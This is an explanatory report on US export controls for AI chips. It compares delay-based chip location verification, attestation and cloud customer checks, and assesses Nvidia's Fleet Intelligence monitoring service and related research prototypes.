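# Chip tracking and location verification compared with cloud customer verification

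## What can be known about who uses an AI chip, and who is placed to know it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers of the largest models use thousands or tens of thousands of these chips together in data centers. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the chips to try to control who can do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions. Its rules require a licence to supply advanced chips to a restricted-country company, meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) extends the licence requirement to some rented computing power.

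A government that wants to know whether anyone is breaking such rules can check the chip or the customer. Checking the chip means finding out where it is, or whether it has permission to run. Checking the customer means finding out who is renting computing power from a cloud provider, and who is behind them.

### Four facts about one server

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a server full of H100s in a data center in Malaysia. A software firm in Singapore, whose parent company is headquartered in Beijing, rents the server by the month and trains a model on it. An export-control agency might care about where the server is, who owns it, who uses it and what for. The location matches the export papers, and the owner is the buyer that the exporter screened. Everything a customs officer could check is in order, but the computing power still goes to a company that could not have bought the chips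 without a licence.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. Its end-user category covers any entity that acquires or accesses computing power, so it includes both a chip's owner and its user. That is reasonable when a company buys chips to run itself, and the end-user checks the paper describes are checks by exporters on purchasers. But when the owner rents the chips out, the owner and the user are different parties, so ownership and use need separate names. Verifying what a chip is doing is another separate problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads separately from the verification of chip location.

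Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. A good enough record of where chips are and who holds them would in principle show diversion, but it would not show who rents a chip through the cloud, because renting changes neither the chip's location nor its holder.

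Purpose is probably the hardest of the four facts to establish, and the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the uses that worry governments most, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing power.

### From the designer to the tenant

A chip designer such as Nvidia has a foundry make its chips. Each advanced chip contains a unique cryptographic identifier, so the designer is well placed to recognize it later. The designer also knows its own first buyer, but how much more it learns depends on the sales route. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Still others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from one of a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.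 The distributors rarely sell to end customers themselves. The resellers are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world, so a record of who holds which chip seems most likely to break off at that stage.

US law does little to extend the designer's knowledge past that point. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. That term is broader than it sounds, because red flags in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and an exporter may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Foreign resellers are liable too, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them unilaterally. But tracing chips through a foreign company's books requires access to them,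 which may be impractical without help from the government concerned.

Exporters file shipment details electronically before export, and BIS can read these filings alongside its licence applications. From these records, BIS can tell what exporters have shipped to whom over the years, but not which chips are in a given building today.

The data-center owner has physical access to the machines, so it can read serial numbers, keep a list of what is in each rack and measure the power the racks draw. It may also be the cloud provider, the company that sells computing power over a network, or it may lease space to one. Cloud providers include large general companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. A landlord that supplies only the building, electricity and cooling may have little reason to learn who is using the servers.

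The cloud provider is usually the first party in the chain that deals with the user. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is being used. From these it could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one at scale, and how much computing the customer has used. It could not tell what data the model was trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

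That leaves the tenant, the customer renting the computing power, as the only party that routinely knows what the work is for. If the tenant rents that computing power on to others, the provider loses track of the user, much as the designer lost track of the chip. Some chips never have a tenant. Meta, for example, uses most of its computing resources internally, so there is no customer relationship to inspect. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should cover such companies too, because a developer could otherwise escape it by classing its usage as internal.

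An AI chip's designer is best able to recognize the chip, but the companies that might know who uses it, such as cloud providers, are at the other end of the supply chain. A check that relies on the designer therefore starts with different information from one that relies on the cloud provider, and neither company has an ordinary commercial reason to share what it knows.

### Buying and renting

Data centers are expensive to build and cheaper to run at large scale, so AI developers often rent chips instead of buying them. A buyer takes possession of the chip, which crosses a border if the buyer is abroad. A tenant instead sends code and data over a network and gets results back, while the chip stays where it was. This use of a chip over a network by someone who does not possess it is called remote access.

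Export law developed around sales. In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking whether its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also did not generally regard the provider as the exporter when a user abroad exported the results of the computation.

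The opinion had limits. Sending controlled software or technical instructions to the user along with the service was an export. US persons also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. But according to the letter to BIS, the provider could not see what application a customer was running, and a duty that depends on knowledge requires little of a company in that position.

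When BIS issued the opinion, a licence exception already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under it, even over a network, so the rules restricted remote access to an individual machine. BIS decided that the bar did not apply to a cloud in which a user's work may run on several systems at a time and nobody can distinguish access to any one of them. That was a fair account of the clouds described in the letter. It seems to fit less well when a tenant occupies a large block of AI chips for months and the provider can consult allocation logs and billing records.

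Two later opinions reached the same conclusion, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The 2014 opinion held that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export. The law firm stresses that BIS wrote all three opinions for particular facts and did not intend them as complete rules for cloud computing. But they were still the guidance in place when BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022. Companies in China could no longer receive the most capable chips, but they could generally still use the same chips remotely in the United States or a third country.

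A BIS rule of October 2023 barred chip exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but its text did not expressly cover providing computing power as a service. Around that time, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The commentary attributes the rise to data centers built to serve customers in China, and says some of the chips were probably also diverted to China. Import figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because chips that will be rented to a Chinese company enter Malaysia in the same way as chips that will be smuggled.

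The 2009 guidance remains the starting point for ordinary cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the November 2026 rule as a significant exception that applies only to remote access to chips for AI-related purposes.

### Attestation and customer verification

Attestation is a chip's proof of its identity and software state, signed with a secret key stored in the device. Typically, a verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with a measurement of the software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer vouches for. Because the number is new each time, an old answer cannot be reused. This makes attestation much stronger evidence than a serial number on a sticker, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it to confirm what an inspector has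 read off a label. However, attestation establishes only which chip answered and its software state. Location has to be inferred from other evidence, such as how long the answer took to arrive, and the chip's built-in key does not identify the tenant. A chip stored in a crate or warehouse cannot answer the verifier.

Customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, covers a provider's checks on who its customer is, who owns the customer and what it wants the service for. The practice is modeled on banking, though Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can host frontier AI work than there are banks. The provider mostly collects documents, such as registration papers, directors' names, a statement of intended use, and evidence of the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. It compares these with sanctions lists and other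 records. A chip exporter can check a buyer in the same way, but only before the sale, whereas a cloud provider keeps dealing with its customer and can cut off service. BIS already relies on such checks in some cases. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. These checks can miss a front company, because its papers may be genuine.

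### Five criteria for comparing them

A comparison of the two kinds of check needs questions that make sense for both.

| Criterion | Question | Applied to the chip | Applied to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the relevant chips and users does the check reach? | Which makes and models can respond, and whether they are switched on and online | Which providers must check, and whether they see past a customer that rents computing power on |
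| Resistance to deception | What would an evader have to spend, know or control to get a false pass? | A stolen key, a manipulated network route, a compromised server | Forged papers, a front company, an account in someone else's name |
| Maturity | Has anyone used it for this purpose, and at what scale? | Laboratory prototype, optional product or routine practice | Routine practice among cloud providers, as distinct from banks |
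| Cost | Who pays, in money, staff time, lost business and disclosed information? | Firmware, servers, inspections | Compliance staff, delays for honest customers, exposure of business records |
| Time to deploy | How long from the decision until the check covers most of its target? | Updating chips already sold, or waiting for new ones to replace them | Writing the rules, training staff, re-checking existing customers |

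Published ratings do not map directly onto these headings. Avellar and Grunewald score effectiveness by how reliably a mechanism would detect a violation by well-resourced, state-linked entities, by commercial buyers hiding behind shell companies, or by brokers set up to sell to forbidden destinations. "High" means that all of these would find the mechanism difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated actor has a way around it, and "low" that a moderately resourced actor can defeat it alone. The scores are, as they state, their own judgement and not the result of tests. They give "high" to delay-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from servers at known places by timing its signed replies, and "medium" to enhanced customer checks. These scores do not rank the two mechanisms against each other, because the mechanisms check different things. Even a flawless location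 check would pass the server in Malaysia, whoever was using it, because it checks only where the server is.

A single effectiveness score can also hide the difference between coverage and resistance to deception. On-site inspection is also rated "high", but it takes so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports. Inspectors may be hard to fool, but many sites may never be inspected.

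Their maturity scale counts a mechanism as established if people use it in export control or in some other verification system. That standard is generous to customer checks, since long use on bank accounts does not show that the same checks work on a company renting ten thousand chips. Their cost assessment covers direct expense, the burden on private companies and the complexity for BIS. They rate separately how much access a check requires to premises and confidential records, although that access also burdens the company that has to provide it.

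They considered only mechanisms that could be in operation within about a year. A check built into hardware or firmware may start working well before it covers most chips in use, because chips already sold lack it and some of their owners will have reasons not to install an update.

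## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Delay-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore sends a question to an AI chip and two milliseconds later receives an answer that only that chip could have signed, the chip is too close to Singapore to be in China. The check works over an ordinary internet connection. Many writers call it ping-based verification, after the "pings", or short test messages, that network engineers use to time a connection.

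Much of what Avellar and Grunewald write about the method comes from Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Brass and Aarne distinguish between finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world and confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country such as China. Finding a chip is hard, and they list several unsolved problems. Confirming that it is outside China takes much less precision, and they think designers should probably add that ability to chips as soon as possible.

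### The exchange, step by step

An unsigned design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with academics and describes how the check could run in practice.

Checking a chip's location begins with enrolment at the factory. The manufacturer gives each chip the secret key it will use for attestation and issues a certificate for the matching public key. If the government keeps a chip registry, the certificate links the chip to an owner and a declared site.

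Once the chip is in a data center, its owner has to open a path through the firewall, because firewalls normally block pings from outside. The chip then contacts a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location. That landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the declared site.

Each landmark then times an attestation exchange. It starts the timer when it sends the random number, stops it when the signed reply arrives, and checks the signature against the certificate.

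The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer, and it also stops the owner from preparing a new one in advance. If the owner could predict the challenge, he could have a chip in Shenzhen sign the answer the day before and store it on a server in Johor, which would send it at the right moment. Because the number is unpredictable, the chip cannot begin to sign until the challenge reaches it, so the measured time has to include the whole journey to the chip and back.

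Most AI chips cannot conduct this exchange alone, so a general-purpose processor (CPU) in the same server handles the network connection and passes messages to and from the chip. The design document requires that the CPU only relay signed messages and never be able to produce them. The time that messages spend in the CPU, its software and the network card still counts towards the delay.

The landmark can do all the timing, so the chip does not need an accurate clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, describes a reversed version in which the chip does the timing and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This protects the owner's privacy better, but the verifier has to trust the chip's clock and software as well as its key. Either version fails if someone copies the key out of the chip. *Mechanisms to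 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance:

$$d \le \frac{v \, (t_{\text{round trip}} - t_{\text{processing}})}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip and *v* is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 100 km in fibre or 150 km in a vacuum.

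Suppose a chip's owner has declared it to be in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. A landmark in Singapore challenges the chip and gets a valid reply after 2 ms. Ignoring processing time, the chip is at most 200 km away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 300 km away by any means. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take about 26 ms through fibre and about 17 ms even in a vacuum.

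The choice of speed depends on how capable the evader might be. Using the fibre speed means assuming that nobody has a faster link, such as a radio or satellite connection. The vacuum speed is a physical limit, but using it makes every circle 50% wider, so chips that are outside a restricted country more often fail to show it. After informal trials with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases. The choice hardly matters in Johor, because China is so far away.

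Subtracting processing time shrinks the circle, but the verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If the verifier allows 1 ms for signing and the owner finds a way to do it in 0.1 ms, the chip can be 90 km further away than the verifier thinks. A cautious verifier subtracts nothing and accepts a larger circle.

Brass and Aarne write the formula without the division by two because they start from one-way times. In their example, a landmark in Osaka measures 4.665 ms to a chip in Tokyo and 24.24 ms to a chip in Shanghai, which gives limits of 933 km and 4,848 km. But ping services normally report round trips, and Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka, so these are probably round-trip times, which would make the true limits about half as large. Either way, only the Tokyo reply rules out China.

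Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply from the Johor chip in 4 ms, which puts the chip within 400 km of the city if the signal travels through fibre. The overlap of the two circles still includes Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam, so the measurements rule out China but don't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia.

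### Slow replies

A chip's owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or routing it through Europe, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". A quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one shows very little, because it might come from Shenzhen, from Johor over a congested line, or from a chip in Johor whose owner wants to hide its location.

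The check either shows that the chip is outside the restricted country or is inconclusive. For example, a landmark in Singapore cannot establish that a chip is in China.

With firm limits of this kind, an owner who adds delay only makes the circles larger, and their overlap always contains the chip's true position. Many geolocation systems instead estimate distance from how long past messages took over known distances. This gives a tighter answer, but it holds only for typical connections. In the design document's version, the landmarks ping each other, and a curve fitted to the results gives the greatest likely distance at each delay, with about 95% of the observations falling below it. An owner can make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing "dark fibre", a private line free of the congestion and detours that slow ordinary internet traffic. The reply then arrives unusually quickly for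 its distance.

An owner can also mislead a best-guess estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delay could shift an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected. For export control, it seems wiser to use the firm limit and accept more inconclusive results.

Repeating the measurement eliminates many misleadingly slow readings. Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the landmark sends a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the shortest time. The design document proposes then comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the slow readings persist.

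A persistently slow chip is harder to interpret, because tampering and a bad connection both widen the range of possible locations. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that tampering would be detectable because the range would become suspiciously wide. That is reasonable if the chip used to answer in 2 ms from a well-connected data center, but Brass and Aarne concede that tampering would be very difficult to distinguish from a bad connection. They suggest a fixed time limit, beyond which the verifier treats the chip's location as unconfirmed whatever the reason.

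### Routing and borders

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km because it went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply that took 356 ms to reach a landmark in Seoul would show only that the chip was within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply would not rule out any location.

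How much this matters depends on how far away the restricted country is. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away. To rule out Hainan, the Singapore landmark could accept any reply that arrived within about 20 ms, or about 13 ms using the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply from Johor could take several times as long as in the example and still show that the chip was not in China.

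Near a border there is almost no room for delay. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, in Russia. Even a landmark next to the data center in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad using the fibre figure, or within 0.67 ms using the vacuum figure. That time also has to cover delays from the CPU and the chip's signing. A landmark in Warsaw could not rule out Russia, however direct its connection, because Warsaw is closer to the nearest part of the Kaliningrad region than to Gdansk, so any circle around Warsaw that includes Gdansk also includes Russian territory.

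The remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips. Brass and Aarne think a few landmarks each would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, while much of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city or subregion. They estimate a worldwide total of several dozen at most. AI Frontiers estimates just under five hundred, but for good accuracy across the whole world, which is a more demanding aim than keeping chips out of a few countries.

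### What the tests have measured

Most published accuracy figures come from locating ordinary computers. The design document cites a European test that located network nodes to within 100 km and a US test with similar precision. The US system, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, was a location service for blockchain networks. Members of these networks have reasons to lie about where they are, so its designers built it to keep working when some landmarks are dishonest.

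Alpay and Alpay tested rented AI chips, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices whose operators register their positions.

| Target | Landmarks used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network nodes in Europe | 80 | Within 100 km |
| Internet addresses in the United States | 450 | Within 100 km for a large fraction of the area |
| Rented Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the declared data center |
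| Rented Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| Rented machine declared to be in Sofia | 30 | Within 3,168 km of the closest-fitting landmark |

The distance limits for the rented machines vary widely, largely because some machines were closer to a useful landmark than others. One device got a reply from the B200 in 0.79 ms, which means the B200 was within 79 km of it. The tightest limit for the V100 was 298 km. In the Sofia test, the measurements ruled out New York, Tokyo and seven other cities, but they were as consistent with Reykjavik as with Sofia.

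One of the original 169 landmark devices in the B200 test was presumably registered at the wrong position. It reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from the distant position where it was registered. Alpay and Alpay excluded it. A government would need landmarks whose positions it had checked itself.

These results are stronger evidence about internet delays than about the security of the signed exchange, because the AI chips did not sign the timed replies. The RIPE devices timed an open network port on the rented machine. Separately, a program on the chip measured tiny differences in its memory timings, which act as a physical fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay bound both results in one certificate and argue that this defeats a relay, since a stand-in machine could not reproduce the fingerprint. But the certificate does not show that the fingerprinted chip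 answered the timed messages. A machine near the landmarks could answer them and forward the fingerprint program to a chip in another country.

A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 came closer to the intended design because it used the chip's ability to prove its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. This suggests that a government could rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, and neither account gives an error distance. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the method, cites working H100 prototypes as evidence that it is feasible. They are good evidence that a chip can carry out the exchange, but a demonstration on a few chips cannot show whether thousands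 of chips behind many companies' firewalls would produce dependable results. Nvidia has also developed an optional program. TechInformed reports that it estimates which country a chip is in from the delay to Nvidia's own servers.

### Satellite positioning and IP addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise than pings. GPS usually gives a position to within 3 to 100 metres, and if it were trustworthy there would be little reason to use pings. But the signals often can't get through data center walls, and the chip or its server would need a receiver and an antenna.

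A bigger problem is that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to fake. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who built a spoofing device for about $200, and a team from the University of Texas at Austin that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem. A chip's owner is even better placed than these researchers to fake the signals, because he controls the building and the antenna.

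Commercial chips cannot use the encrypted satellite signals that militaries have. Europe's Galileo satellites offer a civilian signal with built-in authentication, which the design document suggests as a supplement for data centers near borders, where timing is weakest. The signal would have to be used together with timing, because authentication would show that it came from a satellite but not that the antenna receiving it was anywhere near the chip.

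The cheapest option is to look up the chip's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Public and commercial databases match addresses to places, and the chip does not have to do anything. But an owner can make traffic appear to come from another country by routing it through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN). *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes the method as unsuitable for authentication because it can be spoofed this way. Address lookup might be good enough for a company that has little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose. It can also serve as a cross-check, for example when a chip's ping times suggest Malaysia but its address belongs to a network in China.

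### Power lines and 5G

Two research proposals, from overlapping teams that include researchers at Texas A&M University, still rely on timing but replace the internet connection. They aim to address the variation in how long honest replies take. A verifier has to wait long enough for the slowest honest reply, which leaves spare time when a reply is faster. An evader can keep the chip in a restricted country, relay its messages over fibre to an approved site, and pass the check as long as the detour takes less than the spare time.

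Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate how long a relay the spare time can hide:

$$d_{\text{hide}} = \frac{v \, (T - T_{\min})}{2}$$

*T* is the longest reply time the verifier accepts, and *T*<sub>min</sub> is the time of the fastest honest reply. This is the earlier distance formula with *T*<sub>min</sub> in place of processing time. It has the same weakness, because an evader who can answer faster than any honest chip can be farther away than the formula suggests. Rajaraman and colleagues present it as an estimate, not a guarantee.

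PowerCATS, the earlier proposal, sends the timed messages over power lines and builds a lock into the chip to disable it after a failed check. Power lines are poorly suited to precise timing because signals weaken along the way and the line's electrical properties change whenever equipment switches on or off. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the published performance figures come from a formula that assumes no queues and a constant error rate. Even with those assumptions, the figures include a one-way delay of 5.3 to 7.1 ms at zero distance, long enough for light in fibre to travel more than 1,000 km.

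5G CATS uses mobile phone technology instead. It puts a 5G radio, the signing circuit and a lock in the same package as the AI chip, so the timed messages never pass through the owner's software. Every approved data center would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed carrier. The chip includes its cell's identity in each signed reply, and the verifier checks this against the carrier's records. A fake base station in another country would not match those records.

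Ordinary 5G is unsuitable for this because a device has to wait its turn to transmit, which makes reply times vary too much. In the configuration that Rajaraman and colleagues simulated, a device could transmit once every 10 ms. The timing of honest replies varied by 39.28 ms, enough to hide a relay of nearly 4,000 km by the formula, and the simulated verifier almost never caught a relay of 1,000 km. The proposal therefore relies on a low-latency form of 5G intended for uses such as remote surgery and factory control. In that simulation, a device could transmit every 1.25 ms, and the variation fell to 2.60 ms, or 260 km by the same formula. The verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed from 150 km away, 99% from 250 km and all of them from 300 km.

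These results come from a simulation of one chip 300 metres from the antenna, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. The simulator lacked two of the features that make low-latency 5G fast, and Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate the comparison with the carrier's records. They do not claim that their numbers are an upper or lower bound on real performance. The design also needs a private cell at every site and new chip packages, so it could not help with chips already sold.

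5G CATS is also not obviously more precise than using the internet. The B200's tightest limit was 79 km, well below the 260 km for 5G CATS, although the B200 test timed a network port rather than the chip. The stronger argument for 5G CATS is that the owner controls less of the path between the verifier and the chip.

### Chips that do not answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip has to be switched on and connected to respond, so the check reveals little about where the chip is between export and installation. Diverting a shipment at that stage does not trigger a failed check.

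A chip's failure to reply can still be informative if someone is expecting an answer. If a registry shows that 2,000 chips were due to start up in Johor in March and none has replied by June, an investigator would have good reason to visit. Brass and Aarne would also investigate chips that have stopped reporting and chips whose usual delay has suddenly changed, which may mean that someone has moved them. All of these can have innocent explanations, such as repairs, a resale or a new internet provider, so the design document would require owners to report resales and retired chips. Without a registry or a duty to answer, the verifier can't distinguish a chip that fails to reply from one it has never heard of.

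The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for, as with the rented server in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats this as a reason to reject location tracking. That seems too strong, since a check that catches smuggling is useful even if it catches nothing else. Supporters see this limit as an advantage. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". That should reassure honest owners who worry about their trade secrets.

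## What chip tracking and inspection is already in use?

Nvidia says its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 of its data-center chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the service. Inspectors also visit some buyers' data centers, and US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments.

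### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for maintenance. The service helps data center operators find chips that overheat, run slowly or sit idle. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data about the machine to Nvidia's cloud service, and the operator views the results on a dashboard.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the data the agent sends includes each chip's model, serial number, unique identifier and firmware version. It also includes the server's name, its public and private IP addresses and the hardware address of its network connection. The agent regularly sends readings of clock speed, memory use and errors, which can show that a chip is working hard, but the machine details don't include the tenant.

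The agent's code is public, so owners can check what it sends. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change a server's settings, so it could not disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country.

On newer chips, the service also uses attestation. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent forwards the chip's signed measurements to a separate Nvidia verification service. That service compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

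When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it offered attestation only for its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service could monitor but not attest chips from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. The prototype location check showed that H100s can prove their identity, so the limit seems to be in the service rather than the hardware.

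Without attestation, an auditor has to rely on the serial numbers that the agent reports, which can be wrong because of a software bug. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list a fix for duplicate serial numbers on GB200 chips. An export auditor could mistake such duplicates for an attempt to hide a missing chip.

### Evidence of location

The list of machine details does not include coordinates or reply times. However, Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's delay-based location check will reportedly start with Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* adds that operators can use Fleet Intelligence to find chips' approximate locations. These accounts are compatible with the list because a server can time a reply without the agent sending extra data.

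Nvidia's user guide and release notes do not explain which servers do the timing, what delay (latency) they accept or whether the chip signs the timed reply. Version 1.5 of the service added latency measurements, but their stated purpose is to monitor how well data flows from the agent to Nvidia.

The dashboard also sorts servers into "compute zones", and TechSpot describes the dashboard as showing the physical location of chips. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a zone as a group of machines in similar locations, such as one data center or country, that the owner creates. The agent has managed the zones since version 1.4.1, but Nvidia's *Usage* guide still describes the zone as an optional label that the operator supplies when enrolling a server. A server labelled "Johor" would therefore presumably appear under Johor even if it were somewhere else.

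| Evidence | Where it comes from | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signed measurements | The chip, if it is a Blackwell or Vera Rubin | A genuine chip with the expected firmware answered |
| Serial number | The agent on the owner's server | The agent reported a chip with this number |
| Public IP address | The server's internet connection | The traffic used this address, perhaps through a VPN |
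| Compute zone | A label supplied by the operator | The operator claims that the chip is there |
| Reply delay | Reportedly, Nvidia's own servers | Something close enough replied, and if the reply was signed, it was the chip |

Only the reply delay could give evidence of a chip's location without relying on the owner's honesty, and Nvidia has documented it less than the other items.

### Who sees the data, and who can stop it

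Both Nvidia and the operator can see the data, which Nvidia's service keeps for 365 days unless the operator changes the setting. A cloud provider can also set up alerts for machines that its tenants use. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, which suggests that the customer supplies the evidence when BIS asks. Nvidia does not mention a direct feed to the agency in its announcement.

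Since version 1.5, an operator can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an auditor check whether anyone altered the report after Nvidia issued it. A label in the report can still be false even if the signature is valid.

The owner can stop the agent from sending data to Nvidia. The "unenroll" command deletes the agent's credentials, and the agent sends nothing more until someone enrols the server again. Nvidia suggests using this command when taking a machine out of service or fixing login problems. The owner can also stop the agent like any other program, or run it in an offline mode that saves the data to local files.

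The agent regularly signals that it is running, and the dashboard shows the time of the last signal, so switching the agent off leaves a trace. Someone would still have to find out why the signals stopped, as with a chip that stops answering pings.

### From an option to a condition

When Nvidia first described the software in 2025, it said that the software was opt-in and customer-installed, and that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The company had also strongly opposed a proposal by US lawmakers to put tracking devices in AI chips. The announcement of 30 November came while Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. But Nvidia has conceded little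 on hardware, because it is requiring customers to run a program on their servers rather than building a tracker into the chip.

The company's account of smuggling also changed. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reported on 1 December that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was no evidence of chip diversion. Two days later he told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to the newspaper's *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

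The requirement applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", a phrase that Nvidia's announcement does not define. It could refer to companies based outside the United States or to data centers located outside the United States. An American neocloud's site in Malaysia would be covered only under the second reading. Under either reading, a foreign manufacturer or university that buys chips for its own use seems to be exempt, since it is not a cloud provider.

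In its paragraph on the requirement, Nvidia also gives no deadline and does not say whether providers must enrol chips they already own. The company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a provider that did not comply, but it has not said it would. The paragraph does not provide for an outside body to check Nvidia's results. BIS could check them during an audit, but it would start from a report that Nvidia's own service produced.

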